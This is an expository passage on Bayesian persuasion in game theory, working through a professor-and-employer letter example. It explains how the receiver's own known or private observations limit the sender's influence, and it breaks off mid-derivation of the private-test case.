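# How what the receiver can observe limits the sender's influence in persuasion games

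## What is a persuasion game, and what does the sender know that the receiver does not?

A persuasion game is a model from game theory in which a sender tries to influence a receiver through information alone. The sender knows, or can find out, something about the world that the receiver does not know. The receiver has to choose an action that matters to both of them. The sender cannot pay her, threaten her, or choose for her, so it can influence her action only by affecting what she believes. Economists have applied the model to prosecutors who want convictions, drug companies that want approval, lobbyists, schools that grade students for future employers, and regulators who publish the results of bank stress tests.

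Much of this literature builds on a version of the model called Bayesian persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that a sender can often gain from a receiver who reasons correctly and knows that the sender chose its information to steer her. How much it gains depends on what she would know without its help. In their basic model, she has only a rough idea of the odds and the sender's message. In practice, judges also read the file themselves and employers hold interviews. This report covers how the sender's influence changes as the receiver sees more for herself, starting with the case in which she sees nothing herself.

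### The parts of the model

The state is a fact that affects the payoffs and that the receiver does not fully know, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Before any message is sent, the sender and receiver assign the same probability to each possible state, and these shared probabilities are called the prior. The sender chooses a signalling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. When the receiver gets a message, she uses Bayes' rule to update her belief about the state. The updated belief is called the posterior. She then takes the action with the highest expected payoff for her, given that posterior. If two actions tie, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she takes the one the sender prefers.

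Commitment is the assumption that the sender fixes its rule for sending messages in advance and that the receiver knows the rule. In *Information Design*, a survey of the field, Bergemann and Morris (2019) have the sender choose this rule before the state is realized. They point out that this distinguishes the problem from models in which an informed party picks its message after learning the state. They also note that the sender need not learn the state at all. For example, a doctor can choose a diagnostic test without knowing the patient's condition, as long as the result depends on the condition. So saying that the sender "knows" the state means that it can make its messages depend on the state.

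Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong, but they think it is weaker than it looks and list settings where it is a fair approximation. A school can fix a coarse grading policy and stick to it. A company has to register the design of a drug trial before it enrols patients. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the United States Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process, and prosecutors already have an incentive to disclose unfavourable evidence.

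### The recommendation letter

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A professor writes recommendation letters for graduating students, and an employer decides whom to hire. One third of the students are strong and the rest are weak. The professor knows which are which, but the employer knows only the proportions. The employer's payoff is 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor's payoff is 1 for every hire.

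If the professor writes nothing, hiring a candidate is worth an average of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 to the employer, so she hires nobody and both get 0. If the professor writes honest letters, she hires only the strong third of candidates, and both get an average of 1/3 per candidate.

The professor can do better than honesty by praising every strong candidate and tossing a fair coin to decide whether to praise each weak one. Out of 300 candidates, 100 strong and 100 weak ones are then praised on average. A praised candidate is strong with probability 1/2, so hiring is worth 0 to the employer, the same as not hiring, and by the tie-breaking rule she hires every praised candidate. The professor gets an average of 2/3 per candidate. The employer gets (100 − 100)/300 = 0, no more than when the professor wrote nothing, even though she knows about the coin.

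The assumption that the employer hires when indifferent is only a convenience. If the professor praises weak candidates with probability 1/2 − ε, for some small ε, the employer strictly prefers to hire the praised ones. Lin and colleagues calculate that the professor then gets 2/3 − 2ε/3 and the employer 2ε/3, so the professor can get arbitrarily close to 2/3 even if the employer doesn't hire when indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example has the same structure. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent.

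The professor's 2/3 depends on commitment. In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled in 1982, the sender sees the state and then picks a message, which need not be true and does not itself affect payoffs. The professor would then praise weak candidates too, the employer would learn nothing from praise, and both would get 0. In models of verifiable disclosure, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, the sender may withhold facts but cannot state false ones. If the professor can prove that a strong candidate is strong, the employer treats a missing proof as a sign of weakness, and both get 1/3, as they would under honest reporting. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much under commitment as in any other communication game, so their model gives an upper bound on how much the sender can gain from communication. The sender can also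 reach that bound without full commitment. Kamenica's 2019 literature review describes an equivalent model in which the sender publicly chooses how much it will learn and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal.

### Deriving the optimum from obedience constraints

We still need to show that no other scheme, such as one with five grades of praise, does better than the coin toss. The professor loses nothing by using only two messages, "hire" and "do not hire". Suppose two letters both lead the employer to hire. Hiring is best for her after each of them, so it is still best if she learns only that one of the two arrived, and the professor can merge them. The same is true of letters that lead her to reject. Economists call this result the revelation principle.

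The employer must also want to follow the recommendation. That is the obedience constraint: given the recommended action, no other action has a higher expected payoff for her. Let *p* be the probability that the professor recommends a strong candidate, and *q* the probability that the professor recommends a weak one. Obedience to "hire" requires

(1/3) · *p* · 1 + (2/3) · *q* · (−1) ≥ 0, that is, *q* ≤ *p*/2.

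Obedience to "do not hire" requires that hiring an unrecommended candidate be worth no more than 0:

(1/3)(1 − *p*) − (2/3)(1 − *q*) ≤ 0, that is, *q* ≤ (1 + *p*)/2.

Since *p*/2 is always below (1 + *p*)/2, only the constraint on "hire" can bind. The professor's payoff is the hiring rate, *p*/3 + 2*q*/3, which rises with both probabilities. She therefore chooses *p* = 1 and *q* = 1/2, for a payoff of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The left-hand side of the binding constraint is the employer's expected payoff. The professor drives it to zero because, if it were positive, there would be room for more weak hires.

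Because the constraints are linear in the probabilities, a computer can solve much larger problems as linear programs. Bergemann and Morris extend the method to any number of receivers. Their simplest case shows that the sender's influence depends on the receiver's stakes as well as on her prior. A firm faces a good and a bad state with equal probability. Investing costs it 1 in the bad state and earns it *x*, less than 1, in the good one. A government that wants investment regardless of the state should always recommend it in the good state and recommend it with probability *x* in the bad one. At *x* = 0.55, the firm invests 77.5 percent of the time with this advice and never without it.

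### Deriving it from beliefs

The other derivation leaves out messages and works directly with beliefs. Let *m* be the probability that the employer gives to "strong". Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors a scheme produces, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior, so praise can raise the employer's opinion of some candidates only if the lack of it lowers her opinion of others. Under the coin-toss scheme, she ends at *m* = 1/2 two thirds of the time and at *m* = 0 one third of the time, and 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which is the prior.

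Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the converse also holds, so any collection of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some scheme. In that scheme, the probability of sending a message in a given state is the posterior probability of the state after that message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior probability of the state. For praise and a weak candidate, this gives 1/2 × 2/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2, which matches the earlier coin toss.

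So the professor must split a belief of 1/3 into the posteriors that give the highest average payoff. The professor's payoff as a function of the posterior *m* is a step function, equal to 0 below 1/2, where the employer rejects, and 1 from 1/2 upwards. The concave closure of this step is the lowest concave function lying on or above it. (A function is concave if a straight line between two points of its graph never passes above the graph.) Here the closure is min(2*m*, 1), which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at *m* = 1/2 and then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the highest average payoff the sender can get, and at *m* = 1/3 that height is 2/3. The same bound follows from algebra, because the step never exceeds 2*m*, so its average over any set of posteriors is at most twice the average posterior, which must equal the prior of 1/3.

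The sender does best to reveal nothing when its payoff is concave (curved downward) in the receiver's belief, and to reveal everything when its payoff is convex (curved upward). Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician. The politician sets policy at her best estimate of the social optimum, while the lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average, with weight α on the social optimum and 1 − α on a fixed extreme policy. The lobbyist should commission a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if α is below 1/2, however extreme the fixed policy is.

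Partial candour helps the sender in the letter example because the employer switches from rejecting to hiring at a threshold. Two features of the coin-toss scheme hold quite generally. First, when the receiver takes the sender's least preferred action, she is certain that it is right. In the example, every candidate the employer rejects is weak. Second, when the receiver is uncertain, she is, under mild conditions, exactly indifferent between two actions, as the employer is between hiring and rejecting each candidate she hires.

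### What counts as an informational advantage

In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) identify a persuasion problem by the sender's informational advantage. The problem is Bayesian persuasion when the sender has an advantage over a single receiver, and the older problem of a mediator who only coordinates what the players do when there are many players and no advantage. Lin and colleagues define the advantage as *s* − *o*, where *s* is the whole state, which the sender sees, and *o* is the receiver's observation, which contains only part of the state. The difference counts as an advantage only if it affects the receiver's payoff.

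The sender's informational advantage is what the sender knows that the receiver does not and that would change the receiver's best action. The professor may know every candidate's favourite composer, but a letter about composers won't affect the employer's decision unless musical taste is correlated with strength. A fact can also affect the employer's payoff without changing her choice. Suppose she already knows that a candidate is strong, and only the professor knows whether the hire will be worth 1 or 3 to her. She hires either way. In general, if one action is best for the receiver in every state she still considers possible, it is also best at every posterior over those states, so no message can change her choice.

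The sender needs such an advantage to have influence, but the advantage does not guarantee it. Suppose instead that 60 percent of the candidates are strong, so the employer hires everyone by default. The professor still knows which candidates are weak, and this knowledge would still change the employer's choices, but the professor has no reason to share it. Kamenica and Gentzkow state more generally that the sender benefits only if there is information it would want to share. This means there is some belief that the sender, if it held that belief privately, would want the receiver to adopt rather than act on the prior. If such information exists and the receiver is not indifferent between two actions at the prior, the sender will benefit.

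### Whether to call it manipulation

Manipulation here means using messages to bring about an action that the receiver would not take if she saw the state. Half of the candidates the employer hires are weak, and the professor manipulates her into hiring each of them.

Writers use the word "manipulate" loosely or avoid it. Kamenica and Gentzkow open by giving the sender an "intent of manipulating" the receiver's action. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris use "manipulate outcomes" as a neutral description of what an information designer does. Lin and colleagues go further and say the professor needs to "lie" (the quotation marks are theirs), and elsewhere they describe the learned signalling as "somewhat deceptive".

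There is a serious argument that the sender does nothing improper. The receiver can ignore any message and act as she would have without it, so she acts differently only when the message gives another action a higher expected payoff. A Bayesian receiver who knows the scheme therefore does at least as well, on average across messages, as she would by ignoring it. It is also hard to find a falsehood in the scheme. The employer knows that all of the strong candidates and half of the weak ones receive praise, so she correctly infers that a praised candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak.

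However, she hires 100 people she would have turned away had she known what the professor knew. Compared with honest letters, she loses 1/3 per candidate and the professor gains 1/3, so the coin toss only transfers payoff from her to the professor. The dispute seems to be mostly about the benchmark. The employer is no worse off than she would be if the professor said nothing, but she is clearly worse off than if she could see the state herself. The definition above uses the second benchmark and leaves open whether the receiver is worse off than she would be with no sender. It also depends partly on the word "uses". An honest but imperfect medical test also sends some healthy people to treatment, and nobody would call that manipulation. Unlike the laboratory, the professor chose to be imprecise in order to gain from it.

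The guarantee that the receiver never does worse holds only if she knows the scheme, applies Bayes' rule and decides alone. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who designs an experiment to win a vote. In one example, a result that rules out one state is enough to make voters B and C approve the proposal. Under the politician's best experiment, the proposal passes whatever the result, and all the voters end up strictly worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark in their conclusion that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be involved. That inference is sound for a single receiver, but the voters in an electorate can all reason correctly and still end up worse off.

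### Three ways to measure influence

Influence can mean the sender's payoff under its best scheme, or the sender's gain over silence, which is that payoff minus what the sender gets if it says nothing. One may instead care mainly about the receiver's payoff. When one third of the candidates are strong, these three figures are 2/3, 2/3 and 0. The sender's payoff and gain are equal in this case, but they can differ when the share of strong candidates changes.

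| Share of strong candidates | Professor's payoff, silence | Professor's payoff, best scheme | Gain over silence | Employer's payoff, best scheme | Employer's payoff, honest letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

As the pool improves from 0.45 to 0.60, the professor's payoff rises to its maximum, but the gain over staying silent falls to zero. A professor whose students all find jobs may have written very persuasive letters or may not have needed to write any, so a sender's high payoff doesn't by itself show that it has power over the receiver. The employer's payoff stays at zero as long as the letters affect her hiring decisions, and turns positive only when she would hire without them.

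### When one source tells the receiver more than another

The standard definition of observing "more" comes from the statistician David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s. One source of information is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second.

The employer might give candidates one of two tests. Test A classifies both strong and weak candidates correctly nine times in ten, and test B does so seven times in ten. Reversing A's result at random one time in four makes it correct with probability 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.7, so the altered test is equivalent to B. Nobody can do better with B than with A, because anyone who has A's result can reproduce B this way. If the employer has no letters and relies only on a test, A is worth about 0.23 per candidate to her and B about 0.03. One test is more informative than another if randomly altering its result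 can reproduce the other. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when every decision-maker, whatever her payoffs and prior, does at least as well with the first test.

Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked. Suppose test C passes half of the strong candidates and none of the weak, and test D passes all of the strong and half of the weak. Only a pass on C proves that a candidate is strong, and only a fail on D proves that a candidate is weak, so neither test is a noisy version of the other. The employer in the example prefers C, which is worth 1/6 to her, while D is worth 0. An employer who loses only 1/4 on a weak hire prefers D, which is worth 1/4 to her, while C is worth 1/6.

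Test D has the same probabilities as the professor's best scheme. A signalling scheme is itself a source of information, and Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that choosing one means choosing how much noise to add to everything the sender could reveal. The professor's schemes range from silence, which is the least informative, to honest letters, which are the most. The best scheme starts with the honest letters and turns half of the unfavourable ones into praise.

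## What does the sender lose when it knows what the receiver sees?

Suppose the employer in the letter example tests every candidate before she reads the letters, and the professor sees the results too. The test result is then a known observation, meaning one that the receiver makes and the sender also sees. The professor still knows who is strong, and can now follow one rule for candidates who passed and another for those who failed. The professor's best payoff never rises as the test becomes more informative, and the payoff falls once the test is informative enough.

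In their 2016 note, Bergemann and Morris call this "omniscient persuasion", because the sender's messages can depend on the receiver's information as well as on the state. They note that work on informed receivers had mostly made other assumptions, even though this one is sometimes the most natural. For example, a bank regulator can read the same newspapers and public reports as the depositors. It may be unable to suppress them, but it can take them into account when deciding what else to release.

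### Why a better test cannot help the professor

Once the employer has seen a test result she holds a new belief, and the professor faces the original persuasion problem with that belief in place of the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result in *Bayesian Persuasion* applies to the new problem just as it did to the old one, so the professor's best payoff is the height of the concave closure at the new belief. Before the test, the professor can expect the average of these heights. Write *V* for the concave closure, *P*(*x*) for the probability of result *x*, and *m*(*x*) for the employer's belief after it. The professor's best payoff is then

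*W* = Σ *P*(*x*) · *V*(*m*(*x*)), summed over the possible results.

By Bayes' rule, the beliefs *m*(*x*) average to the prior. Because *V* is concave, its average height at several points is at most its height at the average of those points (Jensen's inequality). So *W* is at most the height of *V* at the prior, which is what the professor gets from an employer who has no test.

Test A is right nine times in ten, and test B randomly reverses one in four of A's results. Suppose the employer sees B's result first and then the A result behind it. Once she has A's result, B's adds nothing, because the two differ only by noise. Her belief after B is therefore the average of the beliefs she might hold after A, and Jensen's inequality applies separately after each result of B. Averaged over B's results, the professor's payoff is no higher when the employer uses A than when she uses B.

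The argument works for any number of states and actions and for any sender payoff, since the concave closure is concave by construction. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, traces the technique, which is older than the literature on persuasion, to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games in which one player knows more about the game than the other.

The result also follows without geometry, because a professor who knows which candidates are strong can imitate the test. To imitate a test with accuracy 0.8, the professor reports honestly whether a candidate is strong but reverses the report at random one time in five. Facing an employer who has no test, the professor could announce an imitation result with each letter and then write whatever letter would have been best had the result been real. This gives the professor the same payoff as facing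 an employer with a test. The professor also has other options, so the payoff without a test must be at least as high.

The imitation argument also shows that the result requires the sender to know at least as much as the observation could reveal. If the professor has no idea who is strong, no letter can change the employer's mind, and she hires nobody. If the employer then gets a test with accuracy 0.7, she hires the 43 percent of candidates who pass, and the professor is better off. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest defining the state as the outcome of the most informative investigation the sender could carry out. Under that definition, an observation that goes beyond that investigation depends on more than the state, so the proof does not cover it.

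### The letter example with a test

The following figures are calculated from the payoffs in Lin and colleagues' example and do not appear in their paper. One third of the candidates are strong. The test has accuracy *q*, meaning that a strong candidate passes with probability *q* and a weak one fails with probability *q*. The test is uninformative at *q* = 1/2 and perfect at *q* = 1.

A candidate passes with probability *q*/3 + 2(1 − *q*)/3 = (2 − *q*)/3, and the employer then believes that the candidate is strong with probability *q*/(2 − *q*). A candidate fails with probability (1 + *q*)/3, and her belief is then (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). The concave closure is min(2*m*, 1), as before. Her belief after a fail never exceeds 1/3, so failed candidates contribute

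(1 + *q*)/3 × 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*) = 2(1 − *q*)/3

to the professor's best payoff. Her belief after a pass reaches 1/2, the point at which she hires without any letter, when *q* = 2/3. Below that accuracy, passing candidates contribute (2 − *q*)/3 × 2*q*/(2 − *q*) = 2*q*/3, and the total is 2/3 whatever *q* is. Above it, the professor gets every passing candidate hired, which contributes (2 − *q*)/3, and the total is (4 − 3*q*)/3. The employer's payoff is 0 up to *q* = 2/3 and *q* − 2/3 from there on.

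| Accuracy of the test, *q* | Employer's belief after a pass | Professor's payoff, silence | Professor's payoff, best scheme | Gain over silence | Employer's payoff, best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
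| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The professor loses nothing when the test is weak. At *q* = 0.6, the passing group in a pool of 300 contains 60 strong and 80 weak candidates on average, and the failing group contains 40 strong and 120 weak. Without letters, the employer would reject both groups. The professor praises every strong candidate, three quarters of the weak ones who passed and one third of the weak ones who failed. Half of the praised candidates in each group are strong, so the employer hires all 200 of them, the same number as without the test. The professor only has to shift some undeserved praise from candidates who failed to candidates who passed. The employer's two possible beliefs after seeing the test result both lie on the straight, rising part of the concave closure, so the average of the closure's values at those beliefs equals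 its value at the prior.

At *q* = 0.8, 80 strong and 40 weak candidates pass, and 20 strong and 160 weak ones fail. The employer hires all 120 who passed, and the professor has no reason to discourage her. Among those who failed, the professor can get only 40 hired, the 20 strong candidates and one weak candidate for each of them. The total is 160 hires, compared with 200 without the test. Without the test, the professor could get one weak candidate hired for every strong one in the pool. With the test, there are 40 more strong candidates than weak ones among those who passed, and the professor cannot use this surplus to get more weak candidates who failed hired, because the employer can tell the two groups apart.

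The employer gains whatever the professor loses. The professor's payoff is the number of strong hires plus the number of weak hires, and the employer's is the number of strong hires minus the number of weak hires, so the two add up to twice the number of strong hires. All the strong candidates get jobs at every value of *q*, so the sum stays at 2/3. The test gradually returns to the employer the payoff that the coin toss had shifted to the professor.

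There is a range over which a known observation does the sender no harm because the employer switches from one action to another at a threshold. In the lobbying example from *Bayesian Persuasion*, the politician instead adjusts policy a little whenever her estimate of the best policy moves a little. Kamenica and Gentzkow reduce the lobbyist's payoff to a term whose average no information can change, plus (2α − 1) times the square of her estimate, where α is the weight the lobbyist puts on the social optimum. When α is below 1/2, the lobbyist stays silent, and their formula implies that a known observation lowers the lobbyist's average payoff by (1 − 2α) times the variance it causes in her estimate, so even a very weak source does some harm if it moves her estimate at all. When α is above 1/2, the lobbyist would reveal everything anyway, so the concave closure is straight throughout and no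 observation lowers the payoff.

### When the gain over silence rises

The result concerns the sender's best payoff. The sender's gain over staying silent can move in the opposite direction, because a test also changes what the receiver does when the sender says nothing.

In the earlier pool, where 60 percent of candidates are strong, the professor gets 1 with or without letters. If the employer has a test with accuracy 0.8, then out of 300 candidates, 144 strong and 24 weak ones pass, and she hires all 168. Another 36 strong and 96 weak ones fail, and she would reject them if she had no letters. The professor praises the 36 strong ones and 36 of the weak ones, and she hires these 72 as well. The professor's payoff falls from 1 to 240/300 = 0.80. Without letters it would be 168/300 = 0.56, so the gain from letters rises from 0 to 0.24. There is also more manipulation. The test reduces the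 number of weak candidates hired from 120 to 60, but 36 of those 60 are hired because of a letter, compared with none before.

The gain is largest when the test is just accurate enough to make her doubt the candidates who fail. With an accuracy slightly above 0.6, the professor's payoff is still almost 1, but the payoff from silence has dropped to about 0.52, so the gain is about 0.48. The gain shrinks as the accuracy rises further, and it is 0 again with a perfect test.

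Whether the test has weakened the professor depends on how influence is measured. The letters now change more decisions, but the professor's payoff is lower, so the professor would still prefer to have no test. The employer would prefer to keep it, since her payoff has risen from 0.20 to 0.40. The two measures can also diverge for reasons unrelated to observation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender's best payoff never falls when the receiver's preferences become more aligned with its own, but that its gain from persuasion can fall, because the receiver may start taking the action the sender wants without being persuaded.

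### The general theorem

The concavity argument covers one receiver and the best payoff of one sender. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) prove a broader result about which outcomes are possible with any number of players. An outcome here gives the probability of each combination of state and actions.

The central concept is the Bayes correlated equilibrium. A mediator sees the state and everything the players have observed, and privately recommends an action to each player. The mediator follows a rule that gives the probability of each set of recommendations for each state and set of observations. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if it satisfies all the obedience constraints, meaning that every player, knowing her own observation and recommendation, does best by following the recommendation. The name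 comes from Aumann's correlated equilibrium of 1974, the special case in which the players have no uncertainty about the state and the mediator only coordinates them.

With one receiver, the constraints are easy to write down. Let *P*(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, *P*(*t* | θ) the probability that the receiver observes *t* in that state, and σ(*a* | *t*, θ) the probability that the mediator then recommends action *a*. If *u*(*a*, θ) is the receiver's payoff, obedience requires

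Σ *P*(θ) · *P*(*t* | θ) · σ(*a* | *t*, θ) · [*u*(*a*, θ) − *u*(*b*, θ)] ≥ 0, summed over the states,

for every observation *t*, every recommended action *a* and every alternative *b*. A receiver with no observation of her own imposes only one such constraint for each pair of actions, and it is the sum of these constraints over all the values of *t*. If every term in a sum is at least zero, so is the sum, but a sum can be positive while one of its terms is negative. An extra observation therefore replaces each constraint with several that are jointly harder to satisfy.

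In the letter example with no test, the constraint on "hire" requires the employer to hire at least as many strong candidates as weak ones. With a test, this must hold separately among those who passed and those who failed. The coin-toss outcome, in which she hires all 100 strong candidates and 100 weak ones, meets the single constraint. At *q* = 0.8 it cannot meet both, because the passing group has only 40 weak candidates and the constraint allows her to hire only 20 from the failing group.

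The constraints on "do not hire" multiply in the same way, so the theorem also applies to senders with other goals. A professor who wanted nobody hired could succeed against an employer with no test by saying nothing. At *q* = 0.8, for the employer to reject strong candidates who passed the test, the same message must cover at least as many weak candidates who passed. Only 40 weak candidates passed, so she hires at least 40 of the 80 strong candidates who passed, whatever the professor writes.

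In their note, Bergemann and Morris explain that the set of outcomes shrinks when the receiver has more information because that information tightens the obedience constraints. Giving her less information never rules an outcome out, since the sender can supply whatever she lacks. For a single receiver, they find that the set shrinks in every decision problem if and only if the new source is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

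The "only if" matters when Blackwell's criterion cannot rank two sources, as with tests C and D from earlier. Which of them hurts the professor more depends on the employer's payoffs. Test C passed half of the strong candidates and no weak ones, while test D passed all of the strong and half of the weak. If the original employer makes C's results known, the professor's best payoff is 1/2, and if she makes D's known, it is still 2/3. The order reverses if the employer loses only 1/4 on a weak hire. This employer hires everyone by default, and after C she is still willing to hire those who failed, so the professor keeps a payoff of 1. After D she knows that everyone who failed is weak, so the professor gets only 2/3.

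With several players, "more information" needs a new definition, because each player cares about what the others know as well as about the state. Bergemann and Morris use a definition they call individual sufficiency. Suppose each player receives one signal from each of two information structures. The first structure is individually sufficient for the second if the two can be combined so that a player who has her first signal learns nothing more from her second about the state or the other players' signals. Bergemann and Morris prove that moving to an individually sufficient structure shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria. They also report the converse in their note, that if the set shrinks in every game, the players have more information in this sense.

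What each player knows on her own matters, as well as what the players know together. Suppose two interviewers each draw a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and the colours match exactly when the candidate is strong. Together they know whether the candidate is strong, but neither learns anything about this from her own card. A mediator can therefore persuade each of them in ways that would fail if each had even a mediocre test of her own. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris note that neither joint sufficiency nor individual sufficiency implies the other. With a single receiver, individual sufficiency reduces to Blackwell's definition.

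The theorem is unusually clear-cut for a result about information in games, where extra information can help or hurt the players. Bergemann and Morris explain in the survey that extra information normally has two competing effects. Better-informed players can tailor their actions to more circumstances, which makes new outcomes possible, but they also have more temptations to deviate, which rules others out. Allowing a mediator to supply any information removes the first effect, because the mediator could have supplied the extra information anyway. This leaves only the second effect, which always works against whoever designs the information. The players themselves do not necessarily end up better off.

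### Bergemann and Morris's bank and firm

Their own example of an informed receiver is a depositor who must decide whether to withdraw her money. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Running gives her 0, staying gives her *y* if the bank is solvent (with *y* between 0 and 1) and −1 if it is not. A regulator wants her to stay in either case. She has a signal that is correct with probability *q*, and the regulator's advice can depend on it. Bergemann and Morris show that the regulator's best policy never causes a run on a solvent bank, and that the lowest possible probability of a run on an insolvent one is

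max{*q*(1 + *y*), 1} − *y*.

At *y* = 0.9, this gives a 10 percent chance of a run when the depositor has no signal, 43 percent at *q* = 0.7, 67 percent at *q* = 0.825 and 100 percent when she knows the state. The formula has the same flat stretch as in the letter example, but here it ends at *q* = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. With no signal she is already close to staying, so even a slightly favourable signal changes her mind.

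The 2019 survey repeats the analysis for the firm that decides whether to invest. With a return of *x* = 0.55 in the good state, the firm starts further from its threshold, and the flat stretch runs up to *q* = 1/(1 + *x*), or about 0.65. Bergemann and Morris plot the attainable outcomes for several accuracies and find the same set at 0.5 and 0.6. They explain that a signal this weak would not by itself change what the firm does, so it doesn't constrain the government either. Their constraints imply that the highest investment rate the government can achieve is 77.5 percent along the flat stretch, then falls to about 73 percent at *q* = 0.7, 66 percent at 0.8 and 58 percent at 0.9. At *q* = 1 it is 50 percent, which is how often investing is the right choice.

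The firm's signal also limits a hostile government. Bergemann and Morris show that the firm must invest in the good state with probability at least *q* − (1 − *q*)/*x* whenever that number is positive. Without advice, an uninformed firm never invests, but at *q* = 0.9 no advice can push the probability of investment in the good state below about 0.72. All these limits assume that the government can tailor its advice to the firm's signal, and they typically become tighter if the firm keeps its signal private.

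## What changes when the sender cannot see what the receiver knows?

Suppose the employer keeps the test result to herself, making it a private observation. The professor knows that she tests every candidate and how accurate the test is, but has to write each letter without knowing who passed. Many senders are in this position. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, give the example of a marketing platform whose customers also consult a third-party review site. The platform sees only whether they buy and, unlike the professor, must learn how accurate the reviews are.

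For a test of any given accuracy, the professor can't do better when the result is private than when it is known, because a professor who sees the result can always ignore it. Making the test more accurate never helps a professor who sees the result. But Kolotilin (2018) showed in *Optimal information disclosure* that a more accurate private observation can help the sender and hurt the receiver.

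### Kolotilin's school and employer

In Kolotilin's model, the receiver chooses whether to act and has private information, which he calls her type. The type may be evidence about the state, such as a test result, or a fact about her own preferences, such as what a hire would cost her. The sender commits to one signalling scheme without seeing the type. The main assumption, single crossing, is that types can be ranked from reluctant to willing so that, after any message, the receiver acts if and only if her type is above some threshold.

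His leading example resembles the letter example. A school chooses a grading policy and wants its student hired. The employer's payoffs are the same as before, but only 20 percent of students are good. She sees the grade and then interviews the student, which gives the correct verdict with probability *p*. The school does not see the verdict.

Let *m* be the employer's belief that the student is good after she sees the grade but before the interview. She hires after a bad interview if *m* is at least *p*, and after a good one if *m* is at least 1 − *p*. The school therefore needs at most three grades. An A brings her belief to *p* and gets the student hired however the interview goes. A B brings it to 1 − *p* and gets the student hired only if the interview goes well. A C proves that the student is bad.

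The employer's beliefs that a student is good must average to the prior of 0.2 across the three grades. Kolotilin treats this requirement as a budget. Each A uses *p* of it, each B uses 1 − *p*, and a C uses none. An A guarantees a hire, while a B leads to one only if the student interviews well. A student with a B is either good (probability 1 − *p*) and interviews well with probability *p*, or bad (probability *p*) and interviews well with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of a hire is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Per unit of budget, the school gets 1/*p* hires from As and 2*p* from Bs, so As yield more when *p* is below 1/√2, or about 0.707. Kolotilin (2011), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, an earlier version of the same paper, called this a trade-off between quantity and quality, because the school can send a very convincing message rarely or a less convincing one often.

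When the interview's accuracy, *p*, is below 0.707, the school gives only As and Cs. Its payoff is 0.2/*p*, which falls from 0.40 with a useless interview to 0.28. Between 0.707 and 0.8, the school gives only Bs and Cs, and its payoff is 0.4*p*, which rises from 0.28 to 0.32. In this range, the school relies partly on the interview to persuade the employer. A more accurate interview makes a good verdict more persuasive, so the grade has to add less. Above 0.8, a good interview is enough to get an ungraded student hired, so the school can also give some As. Its payoff then falls, reaching 0.20 when the interview is perfect.

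The employer's payoff rises from 0 to about 0.12 as *p* approaches 0.707, then drops to zero and stays there until *p* reaches 0.8. While the school gives As, she gains on every A student who also interviews well, because the grade alone would have been enough for her to hire them. Once the school switches to Bs, she is indifferent about every student she hires.

Researchers have found that job interviews have low reliability, and Kolotilin suggests that this may benefit employers because it motivates schools to grade more informatively. This can happen only if schools know how reliable the interviews are and adjust their grading accordingly. The suggestion also applies only to interviews of intermediate accuracy. In the earlier version of the paper, Kolotilin notes that the sender (the school) still does best, and the receiver (the employer) worst, when the receiver has no information of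 her own, and that the reverse holds when she is perfectly informed.

### The letter example with a private test

The following figures come from applying Kolotilin's method to Lin and colleagues' payoffs and appear in neither paper. As before, one third of the candidates are strong and the test has accuracy *q*.

When *q* is at most 0.707, the professor writes letters that can persuade even an employer who has seen a fail. That employer hires only if the letter alone would raise her belief that the candidate is strong to at least *q*. The professor therefore praises every strong candidate and each weak one with probability (1 − *q*)/(2*q*). The employer hires every praised candidate, or 1/(3*q*) of all candidates. A share *q* of those hired are strong, so the employer's payoff is (2*q* − 1)/(3*q*).

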